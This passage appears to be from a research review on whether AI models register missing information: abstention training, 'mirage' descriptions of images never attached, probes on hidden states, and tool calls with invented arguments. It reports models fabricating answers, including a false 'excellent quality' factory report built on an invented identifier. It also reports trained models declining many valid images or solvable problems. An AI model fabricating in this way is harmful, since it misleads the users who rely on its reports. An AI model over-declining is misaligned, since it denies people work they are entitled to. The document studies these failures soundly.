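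Judge-Then-Solve, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, makes the model decide first. Its working must open with a short review of the information provided, followed by a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". After "unanswerable" it must stop and abstain. The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format and then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has four parts:

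- **Format:** 1 point for following the required structure.
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final reply matches the verdict.
- **Task:** the same points as in plain reinforcement learning, but only if the response has earned the first two.
- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, and only for failures. It favours shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it failed to solve a complete problem.

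On an incomplete problem, a correct verdict of "unanswerable" earns 3 points if the model then abstains, but only about 1 if it answers. A wrong verdict followed by an answer earns about 2, because the answer is at least consistent with the verdict. The reward therefore penalises noticing a gap and answering anyway more heavily than failing to notice it.

This makes it less surprising that both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they detected a gap. Training rewards agreement between the verdict and the reply, which a model can achieve without getting better at finding gaps. Qwen3's detection rate was 72.9%, almost the same as with the prompt alone, while DeepSeek's rose from 45.3% to 88.7%. Both models' average response length on incomplete problems fell from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350.

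Judge-Then-Solve also made the models decline some problems they could have solved. The original models answered every complete problem, but afterward DeepSeek answered 92.4% and Qwen3 94.7%. The published correct rates fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. These rates appear to exclude declined problems, because one of the other versions has a higher correct rate (89.0%) than answer rate (76.8%). If so, the share of all complete problems solved fell by about 12 points for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen3. By the same calculation, plain reinforcement learning lowered that share by only about 2 points for each model.

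Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The judge's error rate of about 4% on detection also makes the smallest differences in the table uncertain, including the 5.8-point gap for Qwen3 after plain reinforcement learning.

### Is a written doubt an internal signal?

Once a model has written down a doubt, such as that the discount is missing, every later token can draw on it, including those in the reply. The written doubt is also stronger evidence that the model can report the gap than a successful probe would be. In the yarn example, the reasoning text alone establishes that DeepSeek-R1 had identified the contradiction.

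But a written doubt does not show that the model has settled on a conclusion. In its working on Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 also considered whether the problem involved sales tax, was a trick question or was missing an earlier part. By the end, it may have treated a standard discount as the most likely reading. Reasoning models also write words such as "wait" and "maybe" on problems that have nothing wrong with them, but DeepSeek-R1 hedges more often when a premise is missing. Fan and colleagues found that its responses used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" an average of 44.7 times on missing-premise problems and 4.3 times on complete ones. Since the missing-premise responses were also longer, that is about four times as many per token.

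Gu and colleagues also looked for uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities, using entropy to measure how spread out they were. On incomplete problems, average entropy rose from 0.36 before Judge-Then-Solve training to 0.63 after it. They interpret this as the model preserving its uncertainty about the missing premises. But the increase may instead reflect a change in what the model was writing about. The trained model mostly wrote about what was missing, while the original mostly wrote calculations, which are more predictable.

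A model may also register a gap internally without writing any doubt about it. The older models that Slobodkin and colleagues studied wrote no working, yet probes could often detect that the passage lacked an answer. Some of the gaps in the "never detected" column may also have left a trace in the hidden states. Gu and colleagues did not examine those states, and the probes in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* read hidden states only after the working had begun. A probe at the end of the prompt, tested only on problems where the working never mentions the gap, would show how many of these failures had an internal signal.

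## Images that were never attached

Vision-language models use an encoder to convert each image into tokens, which the model processes together with the text. If a user asks about a photo but forgets to attach it, the model receives only the question. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image attached, it replied that the number was BYR 3342, on a Texas plate.

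In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as an answer that describes an image the model never received, without expressing uncertainty or stating any assumption. They distinguish this from a hallucination that adds a false detail to a real image. A mirage can still end in a correct answer. For example, a model may choose the right option in a test and justify it with fabricated findings from an X-ray that doesn't exist.

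### How often models do this

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and handwriting. They sent the questions as plain text, with no image and no other instructions, to models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages.

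On average, the models produced mirages, or descriptions of images that were never attached, more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depended on what the prompt implied. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models detected the missing image more often in their chat apps than through the programming interface, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. These prompts falsely imply that an image is present, so a model that accepts them is partly relying on what the user implied.

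Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind. The diagnoses leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. But every prompt stated that an image was attached, though none was, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model makes up than of how often it would do so after a failed upload.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

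In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three sets of multiple-choice questions without their images. They used one prompt that didn't mention the missing image and another in which they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason.

Accuracy fell on all three question sets when the model was told that the images were missing. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without this notice in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model assumes an image is there, it behaves differently and uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly.

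That may be right, but the notice also told the model to guess and to explain itself. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the notice reduced fabrication. It does show that GPT-5.1 treated a missing image differently when told about it. Without the notice, the model could have failed to register the gap, or registered it without changing how it answered.

### Probes on answers given with an image

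In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models, but they asked whether a model that *does* have the image is really using it.

To label the replies, they ran each question with and without its image:

- A reply was "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words.
- It was "non-mirage-like" if the run without the image said that it couldn't answer or needed the image.
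- They discarded the remaining cases as ambiguous.

They acknowledge that this label is a proxy. A model may answer "no fracture" without an X-ray because most X-rays show none, then give the same answer with the X-ray based on the image.

They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. When one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another produced a non-mirage-like reply about the same image, the two replies formed a contrastive pair. This pairing makes a probe less likely to learn only which topics tend to produce mirages. Of three models, they kept Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They dropped GLM-4.6-flash and one of four question sets because each produced too few non-mirage replies.

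The researchers fed each conversation back through the model, including the finished reply, and averaged the hidden states over the reply, the image tokens or both. The table shows the accuracy of four kinds of probe, all trained on the contrastive pairs, on the three remaining question sets. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Probe | What it reads | Ovis | Qwen3-VL |
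|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One layer | 65–75% | 57–72% |
| Small neural network | One layer | 63–72% | 57–72% |
| Linear, combined | All layers together | 52–67% | 51–67% |
| Linear, on differences | State with the image minus state without it | 71–97% | 76–96% |

The linear probe detects a modest signal. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 45% to 67%, and the linear probe beat it on every question set, though once by little more than a percentage point. Ben-Levi and colleagues claim that this was true for every part of the model they probed, but on one set, a probe on the outputs of Ovis's feed-forward layers scored 63.3%, against 66.7% for the words alone.

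The difference probe's much higher scores are easy to misread because the probe receives data from the same question with and without the image, and the researchers assigned the labels by comparing those two runs. It doesn't receive both paraphrases in a pair. The researchers don't specify which reply they fed in for the run without the image. If they used the one the model wrote in that run, the states would differ greatly whenever the reply was "I can't see an image", and the probe could recover the label almost directly. Even if they used the same reply both times, the probe had information that a monitor with access to only one ordinary conversation would lack.

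The main limitation is that all these labels are for replies given with an image present. The probes therefore test whether an answer depended on the image, not whether the model registers that no image was attached.

### Habit or an imagined image

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages arise in two ways. In some, the model gives whatever answer usually follows such a question in text. In others, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that.

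Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, which consists of radiology questions. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA, which consists of medical exam questions. They also measured how much a question's text helps the model by taking the log-probability of the correct answer given the question and subtracting its log-probability given only "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the difference averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the text made it less probable. They reason that if the text doesn't help, the model must be imagining something.

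That doesn't follow, because many VQA-RAD questions ask for a yes or no, and a model can say "no" out of habit even if a radiologist would need the scan. The average also measures help towards the correct answer, and a habit can favour a wrong one. Training and testing probes only on questions that seemed to need the image didn't improve their accuracy. The paper presents the split as a hypothesis, and no one has yet tested it by altering the supposed imagined image and checking whether the answer changes.

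### Probing a black image

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) come closest to testing whether a model registers a missing image. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions whose images had been replaced with black rectangles of the same size. A linear probe at the last text token separated black images from real ones with at least 0.99 accuracy in every model, and with at least 0.996 from the first layer onwards in eight of them.

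The models nonetheless answered as though they could see something, at rates from 1.1% of cases to 99.4% for Molmo2-4B, the worst. With a balanced accuracy of 0.996, Molmo2-4B's probe could have missed at most eight of the 1,000 black images, so it caught at least 99% of the cases in which the model fabricated an answer. Judged by these figures alone, this is the clearest pass of the fabricated-cases test so far.

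Because a black rectangle looks so different from a photograph, a probe could tell them apart by detecting darkness, just as it could detect that a photo shows a beach. Its success wouldn't mean that the model had registered that it lacked the information it needed to answer.

In another, more informative measurement, Hong and Quan checked how much blackening the image raised the probability of statements such as "The image is completely black", and set a threshold of a 4.5-fold rise per token. Their published counts imply that the models fabricated 4,190 answers and that the rise passed the threshold in 3,696 of them (88%). So the black image usually made such statements much more probable, but not enough to stop the fabrication. Flan-UL2's replies about passages suggested the same thing when an abstention ranked second.

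(Hong and Quan first reported that 75.9% of all cases combined a registered black image, a substantial effect on the model's predictions and a fabricated answer. They have since corrected this to 28.1%, because their earlier test counted many explicit refusals as fabrications.)

The probe was almost perfect for both Qwen2.5-VL 7B and the newer Qwen3-VL 8B, but the older model fabricated answers to 45.8% of the black-image questions and the newer one to 4.7%. Hong and Quan suspect that post-training made the difference, but they can't separate its effect from that of other changes. They also don't claim that either model uses the signal that the probe reads.

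No published study appears to have probed hidden states when the image is entirely absent, as in Phantom-0. Most chat messages have no image and need none, so a model could represent "no image here" without representing that anything is missing. Separating messages with images from messages without them would therefore reveal little. Researchers would need questions that require an image and questions that don't, each with and without one. They could then test whether the combination "needed but absent" has its own signal.

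### Images that don't match the question

Using a real but irrelevant image avoids the problem with black rectangles. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired questions from ten areas, including radiology and scanned documents, with either the right image or a wrong one. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reading the last token of the prompt, distinguished the right images from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.903. At a layer they hadn't tuned for the purpose, its AUROC was 0.813.

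Since the questions were the same in both groups, the probe couldn't use their wording to tell the groups apart. The model rarely declined, so few of the detected cases can have been planned refusals. However, some replies to wrong images accurately describe those images, so they aren't fabrications. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that compares each reply with a caption of the image the model received. According to this judge, Qwen2.5-VL 7B fabricated answers for about 31% of wrong images in a similar test. If that rate applies here, the probe's AUROC on the fabricated cases was at least 0.68. The signal was therefore present in many of them, but it may have been much weaker than the headline score suggests.

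Models may also have internal signals that a single object is missing from an image. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found neurons that activate in a distinctive pattern when a word in the text refers to something absent from the image. They built a detector from this pattern and used it to correct the models' replies.

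### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to how these models are trained. A model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and its loss falls as it gives that answer more probability. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, ignoring the image raises the loss only slightly.

Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 90% of training images, and the image always determines the answer. A perfect model has a loss of zero. A model that ignores the image and gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. If 99% of the answers are "no", the loss drops to 0.06. In general, the extra loss from ignoring the image equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

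This makes mirages possible, but it doesn't explain why a model would answer when it has no image. Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training data never include missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't determine what the model should do in those cases. They suppose that it then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, this would also explain why the answers lean towards disease.

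The account doesn't require the model to register that the image is missing and ignore the gap. The first part of the account also applies unevenly. Across the ten areas, the image raised the accuracy of a group of commercial models by 1 to 77 percentage points, so ignoring it would lower accuracy much more in some areas than in others.

### Training models to decline

Their remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that the representation of a question matches the right image better than wrong ones. The second trains the language model on four versions of each question. One version has the right image and the usual answer. The other three have a black image, a wrong image from the same area, or a wrong image from another area, and for these the correct response is to decline.

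Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on ten models, some trained several times, using 1,000 new questions. The share of black and wrong images that led to mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a test set from outside the training areas, it fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. Their judge tended to overcount mirages compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after.

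The second stage accounts for most of the improvement. The first stage on its own increased mirages in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The researchers retrained that model using only the second stage with different examples. The table shows how often it then produced a mirage or declined a valid image.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same area | Wrong image, other area | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
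| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The second row seems to support their account, because training only on matching images made mirages almost universal. But part of that rise may come from the short answers in the training data, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

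The third row shows that a model can learn too narrow a lesson from such training. Practice with black images taught it to decline questions about black images, but it still answered questions about wrong ones. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test messages with no image at all, the case that started this research, so it is unclear how well TIDE would work on them.

The method also makes models decline more valid images. Qwen2.5-VL 7B originally declined 2.6% of them, but declined between 3.5% and 25.0% across four training runs of the full method. After one run on InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid images.

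Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to prefer the replies it gave with real images over those it gave with black ones, but fabrication on black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They conclude that the model memorised the preferred text. A simpler explanation may be that the training largely taught the model not to refuse. They chose the training examples with the early test that mistook refusals for fabrications, and nearly two thirds of the cases it flagged for this model in their main experiment were refusals.

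### Checking the image from outside

Miah and colleagues' own method uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, instead of reading the answering model's hidden states. It compares the question with small patches of the image at each of CLIP's layers. If the image is relevant, the match should grow stronger in later layers. A weighted score determines whether the system may answer. An optional second version combines this score with the answering model's classification of the image as related, unrelated or blank, and with simple checks for blank images.

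The study tested 14 models on equal numbers of right images, black images and two kinds of wrong image. Its mirage rate is a share of all inputs, and a quarter of those were right images, so the rate can't exceed 75%. The table converts it to a share of the black and wrong images. The table also gives the largest share of right images that each method could have rejected, calculated from the method's other errors.

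| Model | Answered anyway, ordinary prompt | Accepted when asked to classify first | Valid images rejected, at most | Accepted by the combined check | Valid images rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 2% | 9% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98% | 13% | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 98% | 10% | 31% | 8% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 79% | 21% | 8% | 36% |

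The first column is somewhat too high because it counts replies that correctly describe a wrong image. Even so, asking has a large effect. The three strongest models in the table could usually report that an image was blank or irrelevant, and they rejected few valid images. As with hints about passages, the request may have prompted a check that the models don't otherwise make.

The CLIP score alone accepted 10% of the black and wrong images, whichever model was answering, but it may have rejected as many as 36% of the valid ones. Tracking the match between image and question across layers added little to comparing them at the end. In one of the radiology sets, the score also did no better than chance (AUROC 0.497) when the wrong image was another chest X-ray, which is one of the hardest and most important cases.

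## Requests and tool calls that lack a detail

An assistant that books flights relies on a tool, a piece of software that the model runs by writing a request in a fixed format. The developer gives the model a description of each tool, including its name, its fields and which ones are required. To call the tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value, known as an argument, for each field. Other software checks the call, runs it and adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it in its reply.

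A required field makes a missing detail easy to define. People can disagree about whether a question is vague, but if a booking tool requires a date and the user hasn't given one, a detail is missing. Checking the call before it runs offers little protection, because the check can reject an empty date field or one that contains a word instead of a date, but it accepts a date the model made up, such as 15 June.

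*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes how an invented argument led to a false report about a factory. A user asked an assistant built on Qwen3-32B for "non-conformance trends" (trends in products that failed to meet their specification) at the bonding station. The model searched the factory's database for BOND-1, an identifier it had invented, and got no results because the station's real identifier was S4. It took the empty result to mean that there had been no failures, and reported that quality at the station was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on its production line that week.

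Chethan then tested the same model on 72 tool calls across six simulated industries. The model fabricated 43% of the values when it could enter any text as an identifier, and none when each field accepted only identifiers from a description of the plant. The zero is close to guaranteed, because the restricted fields didn't accept identifiers that didn't exist. The model might still choose the wrong station from the list.

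This remedy would not help with the flight, because 15 June is a real date. The model could have looked up the station's identifier in the plant's own data, but only the user knows when they want to fly, so the model would have to ask.

### What models recognise when asked

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of three versions of the film. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to classify them, but the models almost always gave an answer when asked to answer the questions. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, which were from the Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

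The first figure overstates how well the models detected ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that called 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones ambiguous would score 70% on the ambiguous questions but could barely tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4 instead tended to call questions clear, so it was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

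The models may also have classified some questions correctly for the wrong reason. Su and Cardie compared the models' explanations with human ones for the ambiguous questions that the models had recognised. The models more often than humans attributed the ambiguity to several people or things sharing a name, and less often to an unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" A model that misidentifies the ambiguity would ask the user for the wrong detail.

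The models asked few clarifying questions partly because the prompt told them to answer. The tested models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. Still, one result is relevant to any assistant that searches before it replies. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable, although they could not show which interpretation the user meant.

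Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations, are in this position on every task. To study what people leave out of their requests to these agents, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 176 pairs of queries. Each pair contained a researcher's first query, which had produced an unsatisfactory report, and a later query that added information. The first query lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of the pairs, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. They then removed the same kinds of detail from the queries in three existing test sets.

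The table shows what three agents did with queries from which all details of these kinds had been removed. Each range covers the three test sets.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| DR Tulu (8 billion parameters) | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30 billion) | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

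A language model sorted the responses using the agent's reasoning and final report, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192. "No awareness" therefore means that the agent wrote nothing about a missing detail, but its hidden states could still contain a signal of one.

The last column is also partly unfair to the agents. One original query was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the operation, the query is about the drug's use for bleeding in general, which is a complete question and gives no sign that the user meant something narrower. DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user originally wanted fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

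The agents' reports addressed the users' questions less closely, but for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues checked, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly. Such a report isn't a fabrication in the usual sense, because the agent has guessed what the user wanted and then reported real evidence about that.

Wen and colleagues think that the agents fill the gaps from what they learned in training. Their evidence is that when queries were less specific, more of the words in the agents' searches did not appear in the user's query, earlier searches or the documents found so far. But a query with fewer details also has fewer words to which a search could be traced, which weakens this evidence.

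In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that showed no awareness of the missing detail. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise a gap mainly when it is serious, which is when a guess is most likely to be wrong. Stating assumptions is therefore probably not harmful in itself.

### Ambiguous instructions in the hidden states

In *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析*, Kaide and Inoue (2026) used probes to look for this kind of gap in instructions for building with coloured blocks. The paper is in Japanese and was not peer reviewed. "Put the green block on top" is ambiguous if the block could go on top in several places. A model that doesn't notice the ambiguity, or doesn't mention it, picks a position. Kaide and Inoue also count instructions as ambiguous if they contradict the existing arrangement of blocks, so not every ambiguous instruction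 is missing a detail.

Kaide and Inoue tested five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an instruction as flagged as ambiguous if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "unclear" or gave no valid building command. When the prompt didn't hint that instructions might be ambiguous, Qwen3 14B's replies had a macro-average F1 of 0.486, about what guessing would achieve. A probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.651 with the same prompt.

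That comparison comes close to the fabricated-cases test. If the model's own flags were little better than random, the ambiguous instructions it carried out anyway were roughly a random sample of all of them, so the probe should do about as well on those as it did overall.

The signal was weak, however. Only 72 of the 697 test instructions were ambiguous. A probe that flagged 100 instructions and was right about 33 of them would score about 0.65, even though it would miss more than half of the ambiguous ones. Kaide and Inoue also report the best result from many layers and token positions, which tends to inflate the score. Other researchers had reached 0.732 and 0.818 on this kind of data by training whole models to detect ambiguity, so the instructions contain more information than the probes found.

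Telling the models that an instruction might be ambiguous removed much of the gap between the probes' scores and the replies' scores. With this hint, worked examples and room to reason, the replies scored 0.511 to 0.624 across the five models and the probes scored 0.584 to 0.625. The two scores were almost identical for Qwen3 14B. As with Flan-T5 on questions about passages, the hint changed the models' replies much more than it changed what a probe could detect.

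When Qwen3 14B reasoned first, without a hint or examples, its success on clear instructions rose from 23.7% to 51.4%, but the probe's score fell slightly, from 0.651 to 0.608. With examples, reasoning left the probe's score almost unchanged. A model may therefore become much better at carrying out instructions without representing more clearly which ones are incomplete.

### Detecting a wrong call

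Other probes for tool use detect whether a call is wrong, whatever the reason. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, gave three open models tasks such as calculating a loan payment or a body mass index. They removed the correct call from existing conversations and had the model write its own. After standardising the format, they labelled the new call as wrong if its tool name or arguments differed from the original's.

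From each finished call, they took the last layer's states at the first token of the tool's name and at the closing bracket, plus the average of its states over all the argument tokens. A small neural network then classified the call from these states. For comparison, they had each model write the call three times and checked whether the versions agreed.

The table includes a trivial method that accepts every call as correct, so its accuracy is the share of calls in the test that are correct.

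| Model | Wrong calls | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy if every call is accepted | Wrong calls caught by the probe | Wrong calls caught by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

For Qwen 7B, the probe was less accurate than accepting every call. Repetition was 94% to 95% accurate for all three models. Healy and colleagues claim that their probe caught more errors than repetition did, but they compare the probe's average over right and wrong calls with repetition's result on wrong calls alone. When both methods are measured on wrong calls alone, the probe did better only for Qwen 7B.

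Even these results may overstate how well the probe works. Healy and colleagues planned to test it on a fifth of the 2,411 calls, but for two of the models the test counts add up to all 2,411, which suggests that the scores include calls from the training set. The probe's real advantage is that it takes little compute, because it needs only one run of the model.

Running the same request several times may be a good way to detect guessed details. If the request gives no date, the model might enter 15 June in one run and 20 June in the next, and the difference would show that it was guessing. This method would miss a value that the model guesses the same way every time, such as one passenger.

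Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They had 18 open models write calls for 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. They excluded four models that made too many mistakes and trained linear probes on the other 14, using the last token of the finished call. The leaderboard's checker labeled each call correct or wrong. For most models, the probes separated wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.80, and they worked best in the middle and later layers. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion.

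These probes would be hard to use as alarms because they flag many correct calls. A probe on one of the 70-billion-parameter models that caught 90% of the wrong calls also flagged about 34% of the correct ones. These models get about 89% of their calls right, so in 1,000 calls the probe would catch 99 of 110 wrong ones and raise about 300 false alarms.

Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others. Probes trained only on wrong values, empty required fields and malformed calls could still detect invented field names and values of the wrong type, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many of the models. Yeats and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have a general representation of an incorrect call.

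The tool's programming language is a simpler explanation for much of this. Of the 750 requests, 150 involve Java or JavaScript tools and the rest involve Python tools, and the models did much worse on the Java and JavaScript requests. Qwen3 8B, for example, made 59 of its 84 mistakes there. A detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript request, without examining the call, would flag 70% of this model's wrong calls and 14% of its correct ones, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.70 − 0.14) / 2, or 0.78.

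The same detector would score between 0.68 and 0.79 on the four models with 70 billion parameters. It would also transfer from one kind of error to another if both kinds were concentrated in the harder languages. The probes' published scores are somewhat higher, so the probes may well have detected something about the calls too. Results for the Python requests alone would help show how much they detected.

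Neither set of labels identifies missing details. A call with the wrong date counts as wrong whether the user gave no date or gave one that the model misread. The leaderboard's "missing parameter" category covers calls in which the model left a required field empty, which is closer to the opposite of fabrication. Such calls accounted for less than 2% of the calls by each model that Yeats and colleagues probed.

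Both probes also used hidden states taken after the model had written the call. Those states reflect the invented value itself, so a probe could be responding to a name like BOND-1 that looks unlike the others. A successful probe would therefore not show that the model had registered that information was missing before it made up a value.

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model called a tool. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from two or three requests that should use it, then used the cosine to compare a new request with each average. The model was more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to two tools. This signal predicted wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, and on three of them it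 did better than the model's confidence in the first token of its reply.

Wu and colleagues also changed which tool the model called by subtracting one tool's average from another's and adding most of the difference to the hidden state. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs they tried, while random changes of the same size almost never did. The hidden state before the call therefore affects which tool the model uses.

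Some models adapted their arguments after a switch to a new tool, but they did the same when the researchers simply supplied the new tool's name. The researchers could not control the value of an argument by steering, possibly because the model selects a tool by the end of the prompt but selects each value later, when it reaches the field. If so, the end of the prompt may be too early to look for a signal that a particular value is missing.

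### Deciding whether a tool is needed

A model can also lack something that a tool could provide, such as a fact it never learned or the result of a long calculation. If it answers without the tool, it may make up the answer. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether models recognise these cases. The tasks range from easy, such as naming the capital of France, to hard, such as looking up an invented place. Others involve large sums or tracing what a program does.

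A task can be easy for one model and impossible for another, so the researchers had each model attempt every task without tools and labelled the tasks it failed as needing a tool for that model. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt, using 900 tasks for training and 2,250 others for testing. Across six models, the AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96. It was still 0.83 to 0.96 among tasks of the same difficulty level, so difficulty alone didn't explain the result.

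The label is whether the model will fail on its own, similar to what Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes predicted for trivia and sums. The scores here are higher, probably in part because the training and test tasks came from the same 15 settings. Some of the signal may also be the response to unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found, since many of the hard tasks involve things Sun and colleagues made up.

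The six models' main fault, however, was using tools they didn't need, rather than fabrication. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools sparingly reduced unnecessary calls but also discouraged necessary ones. Asking them to reason about whether they needed a tool hurt the two Llama models even more, which said they would call a tool and then failed to write a valid call. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

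Sun and colleagues therefore used the probe to make the decision, in a method they call Probe&Prefill. It has three steps:

1. The probe reads the hidden states at the end of the prompt and estimates the probability that the model needs a tool.
2. The system compares this probability with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
3. The system writes the first sentence of the reply. Above the threshold, it writes "I need to use a tool for this question." Below it, it writes "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The model continues from there.

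With a threshold of 0.5, this reduced tool calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The instruction to use tools sparingly eliminated about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The inserted sentence had only a partial effect on the Llama models, so Sun and colleagues also gave them the beginning of either a tool call or a direct answer.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. Their probe shows that an observer can decode the need, but Probe&Prefill doesn't show that the model was using the signal or could have reported it. Probe&Prefill inserts a sentence that gives the model the probe's prediction as text, much as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* used an instruction to tell reasoning models that a question might lack information.

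Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked more closely at the step from needing a tool to calling one. They had four models attempt 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. If a model got a problem or question wrong even once, they counted it as needing a tool there. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it used the tool. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the results for arithmetic.

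| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Used it when needed | Used it when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 578 | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B | 834 | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models answered without the calculator on at least 70% of the problems for which they needed it. Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator slightly less often when it needed help than when it didn't. A model counts as needing help even if it solves the problem nine times out of ten on its own, so many of these answers were probably right. But needing the calculator evidently had little influence on whether most of these models used it.

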